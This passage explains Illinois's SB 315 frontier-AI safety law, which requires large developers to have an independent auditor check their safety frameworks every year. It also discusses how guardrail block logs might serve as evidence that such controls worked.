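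Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed as SB 315, covers large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for a safety framework, the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

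The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended, which is close to the difference between a Type 1 and a Type 2 report. The audit duty applies to the framework, and these descriptions of it don't mention blocked actions. Blocked actions could still be relevant to an audit indirectly, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists risks from a developer's internal use of its models among the things a framework must address. A developer that relies on a guardrail to control those risks may need its block log and its records of allowed calls to show an auditor that the guardrail worked.
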